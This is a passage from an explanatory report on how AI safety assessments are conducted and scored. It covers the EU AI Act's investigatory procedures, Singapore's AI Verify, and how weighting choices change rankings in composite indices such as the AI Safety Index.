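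These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The first requests for information went out later that month. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies worldwide received them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of questions covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and summaries of training data, and went to companies that hadn't published those summaries.

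Requests like these belong to the first stage and don't imply that a company has broken the law. According to Mondaq, the AI Office may conduct its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient. The Office appears to be preparing for that work. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the regulator, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

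Developers could face much more serious consequences than a low grade. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission can demand that developers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A different staged procedure applies to some high-risk AI systems. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and standards, explains that developers of biometric systems must use it if no harmonised European standard is available. An approved outside organisation, called a notified body, does the review. The steps below come from *Annex VII*, on the European Commission's website:

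1. The notified body assesses the developer's quality management system and examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it also gets access to the training and test data.
2. It may require more evidence or further tests from the developer.
3. If it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if it gives reasons and has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking compliance.

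The third step is stronger than anything in Article 92, because a notified body that doubts the developer's tests has to run its own. The fourth makes examining the model's parameters a last resort. This protects trade secrets, but well-presented test results could satisfy a notified body that never examines the parameters.

Under this procedure, the notified body must refuse a certificate if the AI system doesn't meet the Act's requirements, even if the quality management system is excellent. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits and may test the AI system again.

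Annex VII isn't yet in practical use for these systems. Help Net Security reports that amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

### Checklists and tests in AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify uses documents and tests side by side. It has 11 principles, including transparency, safety and fairness, and breaks each into processes that a company should have in place. In *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, the company answers Yes, No or N/A for each process and can add an explanation. It backs the answer with evidence, usually a document. For example, to show that it tells users they are dealing with AI, the company provides the message it sent them.

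Some of the processes are tests. In one, meant for older kinds of AI such as systems that score loan applications, the company uses technical tools to find which information drives the system's decisions. In another, the company runs the same input several times and checks that the outputs stay within limits it has accepted. In both cases, the evidence is a record of the results. If the company ran the test, an outside auditor who reads the record is still reviewing documentation about the system's behaviour.

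The AI Verify Foundation intends the framework for external auditors as well as companies that assess themselves. An auditor who runs the Foundation's technical testing tools independently gets a behavioural result to compare with the company's answers. Suppose a company answers Yes for every safety process, but the auditor's tests show that its chatbot often gives dangerous advice. The answers could all be true, because a company can follow a good process and still produce a bad chatbot.

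The checklist on the AI Verify Foundation's website has 106 checks, and a company can use a software tool to turn its answers into a summary report. An auditor should not reduce the answers to a percentage, because a company with 105 Yes answers would score 99% even if its single No was for a check on which its users' safety depends. Leaving out N/A answers, like leaving out missing documents, can also raise the score. A company with 10 Yes answers and 10 No answers scores 50%, but if it changes five of the No answers to N/A and the auditor leaves those out, it scores 67%. The auditor should therefore ask for a reason for every N/A, and decide before seeing the answers which checks a company has to pass.

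## How weights change the verdict

With equal weights, P had the highest weighted mean by one point. Giving slightly more weight to behaviour would put Q first, and giving it a little more still would put R first. The weights at which the order changes are easy to calculate, and readers can use them to see whether a ranking depends on the choice of weights.

### The critical weight

Let v be the weight on behaviour, so that documents get 1 − v and the overall score is

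(1 − v) × D + v × B

Suppose system X leads system Y by d points on documents, and Y leads X by b points on behaviour. X's advantage from documents is worth (1 − v) × d in the overall score, and Y's advantage from behaviour is worth v × b. The systems tie when these are equal:

(1 − v) × d = v × b

Solving for v gives the critical weight:

v = d / (d + b)

X ranks higher below the critical weight, and Y ranks higher above it. If one system is better on both scores, there is no critical weight, because no choice of weights can reverse the order.

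P leads Q by 20 points on documents and trails it by 18 on behaviour, so their critical weight is 20/38, or 0.526. The critical weight for Q and R is 30/54, or 0.556.

| Weight on behaviour | First |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.526 | P |
| 0.526 to 0.556 | Q |
| Above 0.556 | R |

Q is first only in a range of weights about three percentage points wide, and it never leads by more than 0.65 points there. The geometric mean and the minimum both favoured Q because its two scores are close together, but that closeness does not raise a weighted mean.

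An assessor would find it hard to defend a weight of 0.54 over one of 0.52. They can more usefully ask whether the 18 points Q gains on behaviour matter more than the 20 it loses on documents, and can try to answer that if they know what the tests and documents covered.

A small error in a score can also move the critical weight. If Q's behaviour score were 70 instead of 68, a difference of two answers on a test of 100 prompts, P and Q would tie at a weight of 0.5.

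Changing the scale has a similar effect. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) describes min–max normalisation, a common method that rescales each indicator so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. P, Q and R would then have document scores of 100, 60 and 0, and behaviour scores of 0, 43 and 100. With equal weights, P and R would get 50 and Q would get 51.4, so Q would replace P in first place although neither the evidence nor the stated weights had changed. The original behaviour scores covered a narrower range than the document scores (42 points against 50), so rescaling both ranges to 100 makes each original behaviour point count for more than each original document point.

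### Nominal and effective weight

The nominal weight of an indicator is the weight that the assessor states. Its effective weight is how much it in fact contributes to the differences between overall scores. If w is the nominal weight, x the indicator's score and T the overall score, then

effective weight = covariance of (w × x) and T / variance of T

Variance measures how spread out scores are, and covariance measures how much two sets of scores rise and fall together. The indicators' effective weights add up to 100%.

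Suppose document scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, behaviour scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal nominal weights, documents would have an effective weight (their share of the variance in the combined score) of 64/(64 + 4), or 94%, so the published ranking would mostly reflect the document scores.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally. She averages the three scores, but the publication scores have seven times the variance of the others. If the scores are unrelated, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the overall score, or 78%, and the others for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for the others, but its own formula gives 11%.)

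The dean could rescale the scores so that all three have the same variance, but correlation can still make the effective weights differ from the ones she intended. If teaching and administration are correlated at 0.7 and publications are unrelated to both, the effective weights are 23% for publications and 39% for each of the others. Staff who are good at teaching tend to be good at administration too, so they gain on both scores.

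The same could happen with AI models. An assessor might give equal weight to three refusal benchmarks and one measure of whistleblower protection. If the benchmarks nearly always agree, refusal in effect counts three times. The OECD handbook calls this double counting, but warns against automatically cutting the weight of correlated indicators, since they may measure different things that both matter.

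Effective weights can be negative. For P, Q and R with equal nominal weights, they are about 596% for documents and −496% for behaviour. The formula is working correctly, and the values are this extreme because P has the best documents and the worst behaviour, R has the reverse, and the two differences nearly cancel out. But a negative weight can't be read as a share, so Paruolo and colleagues prefer the correlation ratio, which is the proportion by which the variance of the overall score would fall, on average, if one indicator were held fixed. It can't be negative, and it works even when the relationship between an indicator and the overall score isn't a straight line. However, its values for different indicators can add up to more than 100%.

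An earlier version of the paper, *Ratings and rankings* (2011), applies this measure to six published indices. In a 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but only 9% of the total importance. The four indicators in the United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 11% to 33% but were about equally important, because they were so closely correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". Two components of a sustainability index had the same weight, but holding one fixed would have cut the variance of the overall score by 67%, and holding the other fixed would have cut it by 9%.

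Developers of an index can't always give each indicator its stated importance by choosing better weights. Paruolo and colleagues tried to find such weights for five of the indices. In four, this was impossible without making some weights negative.

The problem also arises in AI evaluation. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested automated judges that read a safety policy and decide whether an AI agent has broken it. Their score has three parts:

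- how often verdicts change when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning (weight 40%)
- whether verdicts change in the right direction when the policy becomes more lenient (30%)
- what share of the changed verdicts were unreasonable, because the case was clear and the policy's meaning had not changed (30%)

Four of the five judges received a single overall score, and the fifth received a range. For those four, the last part accounts for 87% to 100% of the points lost, by a calculation from the published results. The judges did well on the other two parts, so the one with the largest nominal weight had very little effect on the scores.

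A low effective weight isn't always a fault. If every model refused to help with biological weapons, the test for this would have an effective weight of zero because it wouldn't distinguish between the models, but it would still be one of the most important in the assessment. Raising a low effective weight can also make the result too sensitive to individual answers. In the example with standard deviations of 8 and 2, the assessor could equalise the effective weights by giving documents 20% and behaviour 80%. One behaviour point would then offset four document points, so a single changed answer on a set of 97 prompts, worth about one point, would offset about four document points.

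### Disclosure in a ten-model comparison

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) uses public evidence to score four closed models, which people can use only through their developers, and six open-weight models. Each indicator is scored from 0 to 1. Apart from capability, four indicators cover behaviour (resistance to one attack attempt, resistance to 100 attempts, sycophancy and privacy) and two cover disclosure (transparency and auditability). The composite safety scores match a plain average of these six, so disclosure has a third of the nominal weight.

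The data are weak because 13 of the table's 70 cells are estimates and the measurements come from tests with different methods. Ulurmak and Kurban decline to rank the models and call the table an illustration. They did not publish the calculations below, which use their rounded scores and are meant only to show the effect of the weights.

| | Closed models | Open models | Gap | Contribution to composite gap |
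| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | 0.678 | 0.565 | 0.112 | 0.075 |
| Disclosure | 0.626 | 0.358 | 0.268 | 0.089 |
| Composite | 0.660 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.164 |

Disclosure has a third of the weight in the composite but accounts for 0.089 of the 0.164 gap between closed and open models, or 54%. Across all ten models, its effective weight is about 49%. Someone who read the composite as a measure of how models behave would overestimate the closed models' lead by almost 50%.

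Changing the weight on disclosure doesn't change the order of the models, because those that score best on behaviour also tend to score best on disclosure. Claude Opus 4.5 is first, GPT-5.3 second and Gemini 3 third, whether disclosure gets none of the weight, a third, or nearly all of it. The weight does change how far ahead the closed models are.

The weights within behaviour matter more. Llama 4, an open model, scores 0.52 for resisting 100 attempts, against 0.37 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude leads by an average of 0.157 on the other three behavioural indicators. The two models therefore tie on behaviour when the 100-attempt test gets 0.157/(0.157 + 0.15), or 51%, of the weight. An assessor who cared mainly about persistent attackers, left out disclosure and gave this test 55% of the weight would rank Llama 4 first.

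That result is unreliable because the 100-attempt figures for eight of the ten models, including Llama 4, are indirect estimates, according to the paper's table of evidence sources. The same table lists the auditability scores of all six open models as estimates, and auditability alone accounts for about a third of the gap between closed and open models. Better data could change the results more than any reasonable choice of weights.

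### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute leaves part of the weighting in its AI Safety Index to the experts who grade the companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, a panel of seven reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer graded only domains within their expertise, against absolute standards. Within a domain, reviewers could emphasise the indicators they considered most important. The six domains then counted equally in the overall grade.

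The table gives the number of indicators in each domain and the grades of Meta, which came fourth, and Alibaba Cloud, which came sixth. The effective weights are not in the Index. They are calculated from all nine companies' letter grades, converted to numbers on the Institute's scale, where a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0.

| Domain | Indicators | Meta | Alibaba Cloud | Effective weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
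| Risk assessment | 6 | D+ | F | 18.9% |
| Current harms | 9 | D- | C- | 14.6% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | C- | D- | 17.5% |
| Existential safety | 4 | F | F | 10.7% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | D+ | D- | 19.8% |
| Information sharing | 10 | D+ | D | 18.5% |

Every domain has a nominal weight of 16.7%, and most of the effective weights are fairly close to that. The exception is existential safety, which does the least to separate the companies because six of the nine got an F and none did better than a D+, even though the Institute says it particularly wants to highlight this domain.

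Prompt tests play a small part in the result. Current harms counts for one sixth of the overall score, and four of its nine indicators are sets of benchmark results. If reviewers had counted all nine equally, the benchmarks would have made up about 7% of the overall score. Their actual share is unknown because reviewers chose which indicators to emphasize and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

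Suppose an assessor wants current harms to count for more and lets the other five domains share the rest equally. Going by the letters, Meta averages 1.12 on those five and Alibaba Cloud 0.48, a gap of 0.64. Alibaba Cloud leads by 1.0 on current harms. The critical weight is

0.64 / (0.64 + 1.0) = 0.39

Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if current harms made up more than roughly 39% of the total. That is more than twice their present weight, so Meta would stay ahead after a moderate increase, but not if current harms became the main part of the assessment.

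The letters only approximate the scores because each covers a range, and an F appears to cover everything below 0.7. Meta's letters average 1.05, but its published score is 1.32. If the calculation also uses the published overall scores, the critical weight could be anywhere from about 38% to 50%. Letters can also put developers in the wrong order. Alibaba Cloud's grades are at least as good as those of another Chinese developer, Z.ai, in every domain, but Z.ai's overall score is 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's is 0.87.

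Giving current harms more weight would also give more weight to watermarking, user privacy, military work and how companies respond to serious incidents, because the domain covers these as well as behaviour. One reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety when assessing Meta, while Alibaba Cloud got credit for its benchmark results. We can't tell how much of the gap between the two companies' grades comes from prompt tests.

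Anthropic's first place is more secure than Meta's fourth. OpenAI beat Anthropic only on risk assessment, where both companies got a C+, so the difference must be small. If the other domains shared the remaining weight equally, risk assessment would need at least 57% of the total for OpenAI to come first.

The Institute acknowledges that letting experts choose their own emphasis can conflict with treating every company consistently. It treats benchmark performance as a minimum, because real harms such as wrongful deaths extend well beyond what benchmarks measure. It may also undervalue safety culture and similar qualities, because it concentrates on practices that companies can document.

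Mistral, which came last, argues that the Index's criteria were designed for closed models and penalise downloadable, open-weight ones like its own. Its reasoning, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an Agence France-Presse report, is that users of open-weight models decide how to deploy them and can build the safety controls they need.

Mistral is right about some indicators. One measures whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But that indicator would make up only about 2% of the total if indicators within the domain counted equally. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weight models, as Boursorama notes, and all three ranked higher. Changing the domain weights wouldn't obviously help Mistral, because none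 of its letter grades is better than DeepSeek's. Mistral would probably need different indicators or better evidence to move up.

### Trying many weights at random

A critical weight applies when one weight changes and the others keep their proportions. With six domains, an assessor could also change all the weights at once, in endless combinations. A computer can sample these combinations by drawing thousands of sets of weights at random, recalculating the ranking each time, and counting how often each result occurs.

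The letter grades are enough to calculate exactly how often Alibaba Cloud ranks ahead of Meta. If every set of six weights that adds up to 100% is equally likely, it does so about 10% of the time. P, Q and R have only two scores each, so the critical weights are enough to work out how often each ranks first. If every weight on behaviour between 0 and 1 is equally likely, P ranks first 53% of the time, R 44% and Q 3%.

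These percentages depend on how the computer draws the weights. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026) applies the method to a rating of how well positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) systems, such as satellite navigation, withstand disruption. The rating averages seven categories. When all possible sets of weights are equally likely, some draws give a single category most of the weight. The study therefore repeats the exercise with draws progressively closer to equal weights, by raising a setting called the concentration from 1 to 20. At 1, all sets are equally likely, and at 20, most draws give the categories nearly equal weights.

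The choice of concentration strongly affects the comparison of Meta and Alibaba Cloud. At a concentration of 5, where a domain's weight typically differs from an equal share of 16.7% by about 7 percentage points, Alibaba Cloud leads less than 1% of the time. Meta's lead is therefore very safe among people who want roughly equal weights, but much less safe among people with strong and differing priorities.

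The 10% is the share of possible weights that put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Meta. Because it includes many weights that nobody would defend, it is not the probability that Alibaba Cloud is safer. The satellite navigation study likewise treats the equal-weight ranking as a reference point, not as the correct answer.

Which changes to count depends on how people will use the verdict. The study counts how many systems move to a different level, or grade, and records the best and worst rank that each system reaches. It also compares whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. With seven systems, swapping two neighbours only lowers tau from 1 to about 0.90, but if those two are in first and second place, a buyer who wants the best system would choose a different one.

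Weights are only one source of uncertainty. The OECD handbook also recommends varying the choice of indicators, the treatment of missing data, the scale and the aggregation rule. With equal weights, either min–max normalisation or the geometric mean alone puts Q ahead of P and R. A test that varied only the weights would have put Q first just 3% of the time, and could have wrongly suggested that Q had no realistic chance of ranking first.

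### Expert, equal and purpose-based weights

Experts can set weights directly through budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 points among the indicators. The OECD handbook says that this works best with no more than 10 to 12 indicators, because larger numbers put too much strain on the experts. An assessor could therefore use budget allocation for the six domains of the AI Safety Index, but probably not for all 37 indicators.

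Experts may know that one kind of failure is much worse than another, which equal weights would ignore. But they usually think of the weights they assign as a measure of importance, while a weighted mean uses them as a rate of exchange between scores. With weights of 60% for behaviour and 40% for documents, one behaviour point makes up for 1.5 document points. An expert who considers behaviour "somewhat more important" may not have meant that. It would be safer to show experts pairs of systems, ask which they prefer, and work out the weights from their answers.

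The AI Safety Index lets experts choose their emphasis within domains without recording it. This approach is more flexible, because a reviewer can respond to something unusual, such as a serious incident at one company. But readers can't recalculate the grade with other weights, or tell whether two reviewers disagreed about the facts or about what matters.

Equal weights are easy to explain and hard to manipulate once the indicators are fixed. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for how well people can control and oversee AI agents in robots, uses them as a neutral default. According to the OECD handbook, however, equal weights still imply a judgement that every indicator is worth the same, so they are not neutral. They may also hide a lack of evidence for any particular weights.

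How the assessor groups indicators also affects how much each one counts. The AI Safety Index weights its domains equally, so if indicators also count equally within each domain, each of the four governance indicators carries 4.2% of the total weight and each of the ten information-sharing indicators carries 1.7%. If the Institute had instead weighted all 37 indicators equally, the combined share of the four prompt benchmarks would have risen from about 7% to 11%. The Institute could have defended either scheme as equal weighting.

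Some methods take the weights from the data. Principal component analysis can be used to find weights that spread the overall scores as widely as possible, but Paruolo and colleagues point out that such weights don't reflect anyone's view of what matters. The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each system the weights most favourable to it. P, Q and R can each come first with some set of weights, so all three would get full marks, which doesn't help someone choose between them.

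Purpose-based weights start from the decision the assessment is meant to inform. A school choosing a chatbot for next term mostly needs to know how the current product behaves. A government deciding how closely to supervise a developer should care more about the developer's practices, because they will also affect future models. The weights below are invented, but they suit these two purposes.

| Purpose | Weight on behaviour | P | Q | R |
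| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School choosing a chatbot | 0.8 | 58.0 | 68.4 | 81.6 |
| No stated purpose | 0.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| Government supervising a developer | 0.3 | 78.0 | 69.4 | 55.6 |

The school should choose R, and the government should worry most about R's developer. These conclusions answer different questions, so they don't conflict. Both have large margins, unlike the equal-weight result, so neither depends on the exact weight. The school would choose R with any weight on behaviour above 0.556.

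For most assessments, purpose-based weights are the best of the three. Their main danger is that an assessor who has seen the scores can invent a purpose that favours a preferred system. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly say that weights should fit the decision and not exaggerate a difference. Publishing the purpose and weights before collecting the scores would largely prevent assessors from inventing a purpose to suit the results.

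Assessors can also make it easy for readers to disagree with their weights. *EmbodiedGovBench* recommends comparing rankings under at least three sets of weights and flagging every reversal. Weng and colleagues say their weights reflect their own prior view of how serious each failure is, and they publish the separate results so that others can recalculate the score. If an assessor also publishes the critical weights, a reader who would give behaviour 70% of the weight can see that R beats Q without recalculating.
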